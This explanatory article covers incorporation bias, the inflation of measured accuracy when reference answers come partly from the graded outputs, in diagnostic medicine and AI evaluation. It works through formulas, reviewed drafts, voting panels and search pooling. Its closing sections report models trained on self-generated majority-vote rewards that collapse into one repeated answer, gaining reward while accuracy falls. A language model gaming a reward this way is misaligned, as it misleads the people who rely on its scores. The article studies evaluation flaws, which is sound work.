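# Incorporation bias when reference answers are derived from the outputs being graded

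## What incorporation bias is and where the idea comes from

Incorporation bias is an error in a test's measured accuracy that occurs when the test's own results help determine the reference used to judge them. The results then agree with the reference too often, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. The term comes from diagnostic medicine, but the same error affects evaluations of AI systems when a system's outputs help determine the reference answers used to score it.

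Suppose a hospital wants to know how well a language model assigns diagnosis codes to discharge letters. It needs correct codes for 1,000 letters, and coding them from scratch is slow, so the model proposes a code for each letter and a physician either approves or replaces it. The hospital then scores the model's proposals against the finished list. Suppose the model got 800 letters right, and the physician corrected 120 of its 200 wrong codes and approved the other 80. The proposals match the list on 880 letters, so the hospital reports 88% accuracy for a model that is right 80% of the time. The difference comes from the model's 80 uncorrected errors, which are counted as correct because they are also in the list.

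In this example the language model is the *graded model*, the AI system whose outputs the evaluators score. A *reference answer* is the answer they compare an output with, and the *answer key* is the whole set of reference answers. *Agreement* is the share of items on which the output matches the reference answer, here 88%. *Accuracy*, or *a*, is the share of items on which the output is correct, here 80%. Nobody observes accuracy directly outside invented examples. An *independent reference* is a reference answer that someone chose without access to the graded outputs. A physician who codes the letters unaided may still make errors, but the model's proposals don't influence those errors.

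### Origins in diagnostic research

Physicians have to judge every new test against some other way of finding out who is ill. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why many tests were introduced with optimism and later proved worthless. They reviewed a series of investigations and found two main problems. Some investigators had tried the test on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. Others had not interpreted the test and established the true diagnosis independently of each other, which could make the test look more effective than it was.

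Later writers divided that lack of independence into several named biases. In their vocabulary the test under evaluation is the index test, and whatever decides who really has the condition is the reference standard, or in older usage the gold standard. Worster and Carpenter (2008), in *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, set out the usual comparison as a table with two rows and two columns:

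| | Reference: condition present | Reference: condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| Index test positive | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Index test negative | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, TP / (TP + FN). Specificity is the share of people without it who test negative, TN / (TN + FP). Worster and Carpenter also give diagnostic accuracy, (TP + TN) divided by the number of people, which corresponds to agreement in the hospital example. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, decline to use accuracy because, if one person in a thousand has a disease, a test that always comes out negative is 99.9% accurate. The same problem arises with an answer key in which most of the answers are the same.

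The reference alone determines a patient's column in the two-by-two table, so some patients change columns if the index test influences the reference. When the reference changes to match the test, a false positive becomes a true positive and a false negative becomes a true negative. Either change raises both sensitivity and specificity, as Kohn and colleagues predict for the bias.

Kohn and colleagues' clearest example concerns troponin T, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A 2003 study of patients with chest pain reported how accurately troponin T predicted major cardiac events. Those events included heart attacks, which the study defined by a raised troponin T, so a raised value counted as predicting an event that it was used to diagnose. Kohn and colleagues add, in the investigators' defense, that the study was mainly about a different marker, myeloperoxidase.

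Incorporation bias is harder to see when the index test is only part of the reference standard. Newman and Kohn (2020), in *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, use the example of acute pancreatitis, which doctors test for by measuring the blood enzymes amylase and lipase. A common reference standard requires at least two of three features, one of which is an amylase or lipase level more than three times the upper limit of normal. A patient with a level that high needs only one more feature to count as having pancreatitis, while a patient with a normal level needs both of the others. The bias also occurs outside medicine. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* found that all three studies used the police field sobriety test both as a test for impairment and as the reference for it.

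The direction of incorporation bias, toward inflated results, is more certain than its size in practice. Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues (2004), in *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy*, looked for empirical evidence of its effect and found it lacking. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) compared 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses using the diagnostic odds ratio, (TP × TN) / (FP × FN), which is higher when a test better separates the ill from the healthy. In 24 of the studies, the index test was part of the reference standard. After adjustment for other design features, the odds ratio in those studies was 1.4 times as high as in the rest, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 2.8. That range includes both no inflation and nearly a tripling. The Catalog of Bias entry on incorporation bias mentions odds ratios 60% higher, but that figure comes from a different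 comparison by Rutjes and colleagues, between studies that used two or more reference standards and studies that used one.

A biased study can still be informative if the direction of the bias is known. Worster and Carpenter discuss a study of whether X-rays and CT scans could show that children's shunts, tubes that drain fluid from the brain, had failed. The reference was the neurosurgeon's decision to operate, and the neurosurgeons had undoubtedly used the images in deciding. The images still did rather poorly. Since the bias pushes results upward, their true performance was probably even worse, so the unfavorable conclusion stands. Likewise, if a model scores badly against a key built from its own drafts, its true performance is probably worse, though a high score would be hard to interpret.

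### Four faults that are easy to confuse

An evaluation can mislead for reasons other than incorporation, and the remedies differ. *The development of QUADAS* (2003) presented a checklist of 14 questions for appraising diagnostic studies, which nine experts had settled on over four rounds of consultation. The checklist has separate questions about an incorrect reference, incomplete checking against the reference, a reference decided by someone who knew the test result, and a reference that contains the test result, which is incorporation.

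A reference can be wrong even if nobody who made it saw the test result. If a second physician had coded the 1,000 discharge letters unaided and also got 80 wrong, with errors unrelated to the model's, about 64 of those errors would have fallen on letters that the model had right. Agreement would have been about 74%, or slightly more if the two sometimes chose the same wrong code, and the model would have looked worse than it was. Kohn and colleagues consider such unrelated errors less common, because a patient who is hard to diagnose by one method is often hard to diagnose by another. They cite a study of 212 patients with a severe cough, 27 of whom had whooping cough. Bacterial culture, the traditional reference, detected 8 of the 27. A genetic test detected 10, of whom 5 were also positive on culture. The genetic test's true sensitivity was thus 10 of 27, or 37%, but measured against culture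 it was 5 of 8, or 62.5%, even though neither test's result influenced the other.

Incomplete checking, or partial verification bias, arises when the test result affects who gets the reference at all. In one study of 1,366 children, all of whom had had an appendix removed, pain in the lower right abdomen was 96% sensitive and 5% specific for appendicitis. Those figures would make the symptom useless, but they are distorted because children without that pain seldom have the operation. The study therefore missed most children with neither the pain nor appendicitis, who would have raised the specificity, and most children with appendicitis but no such pain, who would have lowered the sensitivity. The hospital would make the same mistake if its physician checked only the letters to which the model had given a particular code and scored the model on those alone. Checking a random selection of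 letters would not cause this bias.

Review bias is the effect of knowing the test result while deciding on the reference. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) explain in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that a positive result may lead a reader to search a scan harder for signs of disease. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of a blood test for heart failure in which two cardiologists settled each diagnosis from the patient's records. The investigators hid the blood test results from them, but not the chest X-ray. An enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure, which mainly reflects how much weight the cardiologists gave to the X-ray.

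In the strict sense, incorporation means that the test result is a component of the reference, not just known to the people who determine it. *The development of QUADAS* illustrates the difference with MRI scans for multiple sclerosis. A reference that combines clinical follow-up, spinal fluid analysis and the MRI result incorporates the MRI. A reference based on clinical follow-up alone does not, even if the doctors know what the MRI showed.

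Other authors distinguish review bias from incorporation bias differently. Kohn and colleagues count review bias as a kind of incorporation bias, and the Catalog of Bias lists incorporation bias under verification bias. Pavlou and colleagues treat review and incorporation bias as separate, yet they class the shunt study as incorporation bias, although the surgeons had only looked at the images and no rule made the images part of the reference. The broad sense, which includes review bias, is more practical for AI evaluation because one act can involve both biases. A physician who approves a drafted code has seen the output, and the output then becomes the reference answer. The distinction still matters for choosing a fix, because hiding the output from the person who sets the reference removes review bias but does not change a rule that makes the output part of the reference.

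### What a reference has to get right

Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, applied these distinctions to medical AI. They examined 44 studies of AI systems that detect apical periodontitis, an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root that dentists usually look for on X-rays. In 33 studies, the reference was an expert's reading of the same image that the system had received. Eight used a reference independent of the image, two used a mixture, and in one the source of the reference was unclear from the published methods. Alkhattab and Bokhary assembled the sample without a registered protocol and offer the counts as a description of these studies, not of the whole literature.

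They separate three properties of a reference:

- *Independence* means that somebody determined the reference without access to the data that the system used. This is stricter than keeping the system's output out of sight. A dentist who labels an X-ray without seeing the output is still looking at the same X-ray.
- *Accuracy* is how closely the reference approaches the truth. A three-dimensional scan read by someone who has not seen the X-ray is independent of it, but in a study of human cadavers such scans detected only 89% of the lesions that tissue examination confirmed. A single digital X-ray detected 27%.
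- *Construct validity* is whether the label refers to the thing that the system supposedly detects. Experts who mark dark areas on an X-ray produce labels for dark areas, and some of those are cysts or tumors. In one series of 1,611 lesions, 5.6% did not originate in the tooth's root canal system; in a series of surgical biopsies the share was 42.4%.

A reference can be adequate for one claim and inadequate for another. If developers claim only that their system marks the dark areas an expert would mark, the expert's reading of the same image is an adequate reference. That reading is no longer adequate if they claim that the system detects disease.

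None of the 44 studies recorded that a system's output had entered the human label, so the audit did not document incorporation. It mostly found correlated error, in which the reader and the system both miss a lesion because the image does not show it. Blinding the reader would change nothing, since the reader never saw the output. The shared misses can be found only with information that the system did not have.

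The possible gap is large. One family of commercial software had a sensitivity of 92.3% on 60 teeth when the reference was a reading of the same X-rays, and 47.9% on 339 teeth when the reference was a three-dimensional scan read blind. The two studies also differed in size, design and patients, so the reference may not explain the whole difference. Alkhattab and Bokhary add a calculation for a system that flags 90% of the lesions the reader marked and 2% of what the reader left unmarked, when the reader sees only 27% of true lesions. If the system's output depends on the disease only through the reader's label, its sensitivity to the disease is 0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73, or about 0.26. Sensitivity would be higher if the system detected more of the lesions the reader missed, and slightly lower if it detected none of them. We cannot tell which is the case from data scored only against the reader's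 labels.

Alkhattab and Bokhary also compared the main reporting guidelines for such studies. The guidelines call for a description of the reference and the people who made it, but none calls for a statement of whether those people worked independently of the test. A study can therefore follow the guidelines fully and still not give readers enough information to rule out incorporation.

### Five routes into the answer key

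In AI evaluation, the graded model's outputs can enter or shape the reference answers in five ways. One of them, rechecking the reference answers only where the model disagrees with them, is known in medicine as discrepant resolution.

| Route | How the output reaches the reference |
|---|---|
| A vote | The graded model is one of several voters whose combined verdict becomes the reference answer. |
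| A corrected draft | The model writes a first version of the reference answer, and people revise it. |
| Rechecking or filtering | People re-examine, change or delete reference answers where the model disagrees with them. |
| A grader who reads first | The grader sees the model's answer before working out what the right answer is. |
| Self-written tests | The model writes the software tests that decide whether its own code is correct. |

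## How a contaminated reference raises agreement

A contaminated reference, one that the graded outputs helped to determine, raises agreement mainly by counting some of the model's errors as correct. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question about each of 1,000 discharge letters, such as whether the patient has diabetes. Two groups of answers match the key, the right ones that it counts as right and the wrong ones that it counts as right:

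agreement = a × (share of right outputs that match the key) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong outputs that match the key)

With a perfect key, the first share is 1 and the second is 0, so agreement equals accuracy. Errors in an independent reference usually distort agreement mainly by lowering the first share, while contamination distorts it mostly by raising the second.

### An independent reference that contains errors

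Suppose a physician who has not seen the outputs answers the same questions and is right on a share r of them. On a yes/no item, the output and the reference match if both are right or both are wrong. If the model's errors are unrelated to the physician's, then

agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

If a model is right 80% of the time and a physician 95%, agreement is 0.76 + 0.01, or 77%. This is lower than the model's accuracy because most of the physician's errors fall on letters the model got right.

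Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a more general version for language models that grade answers, with separate error rates for right and wrong answers. Agreement overstates accuracy below some threshold and understates it above. For a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the threshold is 75% accuracy. If the two error rates are equal, as in the physician example, it is 50%, so an independent reference understates the accuracy of any model that is right more than half the time. With more than two possible answers, two wrong answers match less often, so the understatement is slightly larger.

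An evaluator who knows r can reverse the calculation with a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

accuracy = (agreement − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1)

Here that is 0.72 / 0.90, which returns the true 80%.

Both formulas assume that the errors are unrelated. More generally, on yes/no items, each reference error that the model repeats makes a wrong answer count as a match, and each one it avoids makes a right answer count as a mismatch. Agreement therefore exceeds accuracy when the model repeats more than half of the reference's errors. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, shows how large the effect can be even without contamination. In one example, a test agrees with a reference on 90% of patients, and the reference is right for 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy. The test's true accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%.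 It is 80% if the test repeats all the reference's errors and adds as many of its own, and 100% if it repeats none, since every disagreement is then a reference error. If we can assume that the test repeats at least half of the errors, the range narrows to between 80% and 90%.

Obradović applies the method to a rapid Covid-19 test. The reference was a laboratory test, typically on a swab from the same part of the nose or throat, so both tests would miss an infection if the swabs picked up no virus. The rapid test missed 15.4% of the infections that the laboratory test detected. If the laboratory test detects 90% of infections and gives no false alarms, the rapid test really missed between 20% and 23.9% of all infections.

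Models can also share errors with a reference because they learned from the same labelers. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays from a public collection, with and without advice from an AI classifier trained on other X-rays in that collection. Measured against the collection's labels, the advice raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A panel of one radiologist and two residents, who saw neither those labels nor the classifier's output, could classify only 27 of the images as clearly positive or negative. Measured against the panel's labels for those images, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence about the size of the effect, since the two comparisons cover different sets of images and the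 panel members often disagreed.

### Copied reference answers

Now suppose that somebody copies a share c of the reference answers from the model's outputs, without regard to whether those outputs are right. The copied answers always match, and the rest match at the same rate as before:

agreement = c + (1 − c) × [ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)]

If c is 0.5 in the physician example, agreement rises from 77% to 88.5%, even though the model has not improved. The key has become less accurate. Half of it is now right 80% of the time and the other half 95% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 87.5%.

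Agreement is thus higher than the key's accuracy. With a reasonably good key, this could not happen if the errors were independent, because even a perfect model would match the key only as often as the key was right. *TamilEOT* (2026), which presents a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, uses this limit as a check. Its labels are about 97.1% right, judging from one listener's review of 197 clips, so a model that scored well above that would be agreeing with the labelers' errors. The best model scored 86.13%. But a score under the limit does not rule out copying. If 40% of the physician's answers were copies, agreement would be 86.2% on a key that is 89% right, and the check would miss the copying.

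The formula also assumes that copying is equally common among right and wrong outputs. If all 500 copied answers were right, agreement would be 79.5%, and if they included all 200 of the model's errors, it would be 97.5%. The higher figures seem more realistic if people copy when they are unsure, because items that puzzle people are often hard for models too.

In the extreme case c is 1, and the model writes the whole key. A model that always repeated itself would then have 100% agreement, however inaccurate it was. The effect is smaller for real models because they sometimes answer the same question differently on a second attempt. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured it with seven language models. For questions written by people, the study replaced the human answers with a model's own and divided that model's accuracy by the average accuracy of the seven. Averaged over the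 models, this relative score was 0.092 higher than on the human key in mathematics and 0.055 higher in language understanding. The study also estimated how much a model gains from its own choice of questions and its own writing style. Wrong answers in the key accounted for 67% of the three effects combined in mathematics and 80% in language understanding.

### Drafts that a reviewer corrects

More often, a person looks at each output and decides whether to change it. Suppose the reviewer leaves every right draft alone and changes a share d of the wrong ones, the catch rate. Only the changed drafts fail to match the key, so

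agreement = 1 − d(1 − a)

With an accuracy a of 80% and a catch rate d of 60%, agreement is 1 − 0.6 × 0.2, or 88%, as in the hospital example. Agreement exceeds accuracy by (1 − d)(1 − a), which is 8 percentage points here.

Agreement here is the share of drafts that the reviewer did not change, so a less careful reviewer gives the model a higher score. If the catch rate fell to 20%, agreement would rise to 96%. If the reviewer approved everything, agreement would be 100%.

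The three references treat the same 80%-accurate model as follows:

| Reference | Right outputs that match | Wrong outputs that match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 95% right | 95% | 5% | 77% |
| Half copied, the rest 95% right | 97.5% | 52.5% | 88.5% |
| Reviewed drafts, 60% catch rate | 100% | 40% | 88% |

The formula for agreement holds even if the reviewer catches some kinds of error more often than others, because agreement depends only on the average catch rate over the model's actual errors. That average may not apply to another model whose errors are harder to see. The formula also holds when the reviewer's replacements are wrong. On a yes/no item, changing a wrong answer always corrects it, but with many possible codes a reviewer may replace one wrong code with another. Agreement then stays the same, but the key contains more errors than the formula would suggest.

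### Why agreement cannot reveal accuracy

The hospital sees the 88% but neither the accuracy nor the catch rate. Any combination in which d(1 − a) is 0.12 gives the same result:

| Accuracy (a) | Catch rate (d) | Agreement | Share of the key that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| 80% | 60% | 88% | 92% |
| 70% | 40% | 88% | 82% |
| 50% | 24% | 88% | 62% |

If the reviewer never changes a right draft, 88% is an upper limit on accuracy, and agreement provides no useful lower limit. Scoring more letters would measure the 88% more precisely but would not separate the two unknowns. If the key were instead an independent reference that is 95% right, 88% agreement would imply an accuracy of about 92%, which is above the observed figure.

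The Rogan–Gladen correction increases the error if an evaluator wrongly treats a contaminated reference as independent. Agreement with the half-copied key is 88.5%. An evaluator who believed that all the key's answers came from a physician who is right 95% of the time would adjust this to 92.8%, further from the true 80%.

The correction does work if the evaluator knows how often this model's right and wrong outputs each match the key. For the reviewed drafts, those rates are 100% and 40%, so an agreement of 88% corrects to an accuracy of (0.88 − 0.40) / (1.00 − 0.40) = 80%. Finding these rates requires information from outside the key. For example, people who have not seen the drafts can answer a sample of the items, or the evaluator can plant errors in the drafts and count how many a reviewer catches.

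Statistical modeling alone does not remove this need. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 209 articles on evaluating medical tests when some or all patients lack a perfect reference. Some methods correct for an imperfect reference but require its accuracy as an input. Latent class analysis estimates the accuracy of several tests together without data on who is ill, but it requires an assumption about how the tests' errors are related. Studies cited in the review found that different assumptions could fit the data well and still give different estimates of accuracy.

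### Two equally accurate models

A contaminated key mainly inflates the score of the model whose outputs entered it, so it can distort the ranking of models as well as their scores.

Return to the reviewed drafts and assume that the reviewer corrects every caught error properly. The key is then right on 920 of the 1,000 letters, and the other 80 answers are the first model's uncaught errors. A second model is also right on 800 letters, with errors unrelated to those in the key. Of the 80 letters that the key has wrong, the second model has about 64 right, and these now count against it. It has the other 16 wrong and gets credit for them. Its agreement is

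0.80 × 0.92 + 0.20 × 0.08 = 0.752

The first model scores 88% and the second 75.2%, though they are equally accurate. The second model would have to be about 95% accurate to score 88%, and even a perfect model would score only 92%.

Ordinary errors in an independent reference do not have this effect. If neither model's errors are related to the reference's, the measured difference between their scores is (2r − 1) times the true difference. With a reference that is 95% right (r = 0.95), a true lead of 10 points appears as 9, and the models stay in the same order. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, simulated two medical tests scored against one imperfect reference. The bias in the difference between the tests' sensitivities or specificities was strong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the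 reference's and the other's were not. A key made from one model's drafts creates the same imbalance between the models being compared.

The second model's disadvantage shrinks if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If it repeats half of the errors in the key, it scores 80%, and if it repeats all of them, it scores 88% and the gap disappears. Some overlap in errors is likely. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, found that two grammar-parsing programs that tied on a human-made key each led by about four points on a key corrected from its own output. Each program also scored higher on the other's key than on the human one. For language models, *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that high accuracy does not guarantee unrelated errors and that models from the same family are more likely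 to err together. A key drafted by one model may therefore also favor other models in its family.

A comparison can rank two models in the wrong order when the grader is better at judging one model's answers than the other's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of two AI judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. The judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Qwen. When Fiedler applied the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models, Gemma's apparent deficit grew to 33.0 and 21.8 points. Contamination was not the cause here, but the result shows the risk of correcting a contaminated comparison with the same error rates for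 every model.

### Why correcting for chance does not help

Evaluators often report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for the matches that two unrelated sets of answers would produce by chance. If E is that chance agreement,

kappa = (agreement − E) / (1 − E)

When the classes are balanced, so that half of the model's answers and half of the key's are yes, E is 0.5 and kappa is twice the agreement minus 1. With the independent physician, kappa is 2 × 0.77 − 1, or 0.54. It rises to 0.77 when half of the answers are copied, and it is 0.76 with the reviewed drafts. The correction for chance depends only on the proportion of yes answers in the model's output and in the key, and copying can leave both proportions unchanged.

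If one answer is much more common than the other, E is larger and the simple formula no longer applies, but kappa still rises with agreement as long as the two yes rates stay the same. Kappa is more useful for comparing several experts who have read the same cases independently. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* uses it this way, to measure how unreliable expert readings are. The method's developers found that studies underestimate sensitivity and specificity when they don't correct for that unreliability.

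### When the errors cancel and when the score falls

Errors in the independent part of a reference usually lower agreement, and copying raises it, so a contaminated score can be right by accident. In the physician example, copying about 13% of the answers would raise agreement from 77% to the true 80%. The amount of copying needed depends on the model's accuracy. For a model that is right 60% of the time, copying about 2.4% would be enough, and copying 13% would overstate its accuracy by more than 4 points. An evaluator cannot rely on the two errors to cancel without already knowing the accuracy being measured.

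Copying can only raise agreement compared with the same reference without the copies. Review can lower it, because a reviewer may also change drafts that were right. If this happens to a share f of the right drafts, the formula becomes

agreement = 1 − d(1 − a) − fa

With a catch rate of 60% and an accuracy of 80%, agreement drops from 88% to 84% if reviewers change 5% of the right drafts. If they change more than 10%, agreement falls below the true accuracy. Reviewers might change that many if they believed they had to find something to correct or treated acceptable wording as wrong.

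Contamination by one model can also lower the score of another, including a better successor. Suppose the hospital keeps its key of reviewed drafts and buys a new model that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the old model's. The new model scores 83.6% on the key, below the old model's 88%. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in translation work at Amazon, where the available human translations are corrections of older systems' output and keep much of its vocabulary and sentence structure. A newer model that correctly chooses a more conversational word can lose points on measures of overlap with the edited text, even though its translation is better. Dhaipule and colleagues therefore evaluated their model without using the edited translations as references.

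## References in which the graded model has a vote

Evaluators who do not trust any single source of answers often combine several. They may ask three language models each question and take the majority answer as the reference, much as the two-of-three rule for pancreatitis combines several findings. Medical researchers call such a combination a composite reference standard. Incorporation bias arises when the graded model is one of the sources.

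### One vote among three

Suppose three models answer a yes/no question about each discharge letter. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The hospital takes the majority answer as the reference and scores one of the three models against it. That model differs from the reference only when both of the others disagree with it. Either it is right and they are both wrong (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032), or it is wrong and they are both right (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128). It therefore disagrees with the reference on 16% of letters and agrees on 84%.

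Now suppose the hospital scores the same model against three other models of the same accuracy. Their majority is right on 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of letters, so

agreement = 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 0.738

or about 74%. Both keys are 89.6% right, so the ten-point difference has nothing to do with the quality of the reference. It comes from the 32% of letters on which the other two voters split. There the graded model casts the deciding vote and always matches the result. Even a voter that tossed a coin would match the majority 66% of the time if the other two were 80% accurate. A model outside the original panel would have to be right about 93% of the time to score 84%.

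A single vote counts for less in a larger panel:

| Voters in the panel | Agreement if the graded model is one of them | Agreement with an outside panel of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.0% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 81.4% | 76.5% |
| 9 | 80.3% | 78.8% |

Both columns approach the true 80% because the majority of a large panel is nearly always right. That holds only if the voters' errors are unrelated. If one of the other two models in the panel of three is a lightly altered version of the graded model and always gives the same answer, those two always outvote the third. The graded model then agrees with the key 100% of the time, even though the key is only 80% right.

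The hospital could drop the graded model's vote, but the two remaining voters differ on 32% of the letters, and somebody else would have to decide those. Leaving them out would probably make the test easier, since models tend to disagree on hard items.

### Composite references in medicine

Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, presents the same problem. Dying nerve cells release a protein called 14-3-3 into the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. *Challenges and Revisions in Diagnostic Criteria* recounts that criteria proposed in 1996 combined such markers with clinical findings and brain-wave recordings, but required brain tissue from a biopsy or autopsy for a definite diagnosis. Researchers reassessing the accuracy of 14-3-3 have autopsy results for only a few patients. For the rest, they have a diagnosis made during life and based partly on 14-3-3 itself.

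*Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies* (2016) simulated that situation with three different references:

| Reference | Estimated sensitivity of 14-3-3 | Estimated specificity of 14-3-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Autopsy alone | unbiased | too low, by up to 24% |
| Diagnosis in life, which includes 14-3-3 | too high | too high, by up to 20% |
| Autopsy where available, otherwise the diagnosis in life | too high | too high, by 0 to 10% |

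Autopsy settles the diagnosis for each patient who has one, but those few patients are not typical of the rest, which is the partial verification bias described earlier. The study recommends using autopsy alone to estimate sensitivity and the mixed reference to estimate specificity. An uncontaminated reference that covers only an unusual subset of cases can therefore give a worse estimate than a partly contaminated one.

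The US Food and Drug Administration advises manufacturers against building the new test into the comparison. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which is not legally binding, accepts references that combine several methods under a rule fixed in advance. It even accepts a sequence in which the result of one established method determines whether to run another. It rejects any such procedure that uses the result of the new test, because the procedure will tend to overestimate agreement. This applies even if the new test has no vote and only determines which patients get a further examination. When experts have to construct a reference, the FDA recommends that they do so independently of the new test's results, and ideally before anyone collects a specimen. (The same guidance warns against discrepant resolution.)

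The main objection to excluding a test from the reference standard is that it may be the best evidence available. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, the protocol for a trial comparing two ways of imaging the bowel, relied on a panel of experts because no single test could establish the extent of the disease. Showing the panel the scans under study could inflate their apparent accuracy, while withholding them could lead the panel to misclassify patients. One compromise is for the panel to record an opinion without the scans, then see them and make a final decision. The investigators considered this impractical for a large trial.

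A test can also influence the reference it is judged against without anyone planning it. In dementia research, the reference is sometimes the diagnosis that a patient's own doctors reach years later. According to *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, those doctors may well have used the biomarker under study, and many reports do not make clear whether they had seen it.

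### Search systems that choose what people judge

In search engine evaluation, the competing systems' results partly determine which documents people judge. Collections such as those of TREC, a series of evaluation workshops, are too large for people to judge every document for every query, so the organizers merge the top documents from each participating system into a pool and have people judge only those. Every document outside the pool counts as irrelevant.

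Since people still decide what is relevant, a system gets no credit for submitting a bad document. The contamination instead causes other systems to lose credit for good ones. If a new search engine finds a relevant document that no participant ranked highly, that document is marked irrelevant in the key. Participants do not have this problem with their own top documents, which are always in the pool.

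Researchers can estimate the advantage by scoring a system as if it had not taken part, which means removing from the key the relevant documents that only it contributed. Suppose a query has 50 known relevant documents and a system retrieved 30 of them, including 5 that no other system put in the pool. Its recall, the share of relevant documents that it found, is 30/50, or 60%. Removing those 5 from the key lowers its recall to 25/45, or about 56%. The drop of about 4 points estimates what a similar newcomer would lose.

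In *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, Zobel (1998) examined the TREC results in detail and concluded that the relative performance of the systems appeared reliable. But their recall was generally overestimated, because many relevant documents had probably never entered the pool.

The leave-one-out check works less well when the participants resemble each other. If a team enters two versions of one system, removing only one leaves the documents they both found in the pool, so the check has to remove all of the team's entries together. If every participant searches by matching words, none will have many unique documents and the check will find little bias, even though a newcomer that searches by meaning could lose credit for many relevant documents.

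### A model that supplies every vote

At the extreme, all the votes come from the graded model. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained language models this way on questions without an answer key. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely:

1. The model answers a question 64 times, with some randomness, so the answers can differ.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the reference.
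3. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it does not.
4. Training adjusts the model using 32 of the answers. The adjusted model then votes on the next round of references.

The average reward measures the model's agreement with an answer key made from its own outputs. To find out whether the model had improved, Zuo and colleagues scored it against the true answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the 500 problems of MATH-500, but slipped from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In each case the model had trained on the test questions themselves, though without their answers. A single answer from the trained model was right more often than the original model's majority answer, so the model had done more than learn to repeat its initial votes.

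### Why one repeated wrong answer earns full reward

A model that answers "0" all 64 times earns the full reward each time, whether or not 0 is correct. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that the best strategy under this reward is to give the same response to every question. If the questions are hard for the model, this strategy may also be easier to learn than solving them.

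He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how the majority answer takes over. Let p be the probability that the model gives the current majority answer. If one round of training ran to its optimum, the new probability would be

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

where k is greater than 1 and is larger when training lets the model move further from its previous version. If k is 3, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 67%, then 86%, then 95%. Real training covers only part of that distance in each step, but as long as the majority answer stays the same and its probability keeps rising, it approaches 100%. The formula contains nothing about correctness. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a separate proof.

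Experiments confirm that agreement can rise while accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 hard mathematics problems. For the first few hundred steps, the model improved about as fast as one trained with correct answers. Its accuracy on other problems peaked around 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. By then the model was writing essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

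He and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, by adjusting the training settings, but even the most stable combination of settings failed after about 1,000 steps. The subject of the questions also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that only models with extra mathematical training improved under majority voting. A general model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved temporarily on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps.

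Zuo and colleagues' models may have avoided this because they trained on small sets of questions. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its answers to nearly every problem came to agree, and accuracy stayed high. They suggest that once all the answers to a problem agree, the model can learn nothing more from the reward. A large collection keeps providing questions on which the answers still differ, so the model can still gain reward by finding a shortcut that works on every question.

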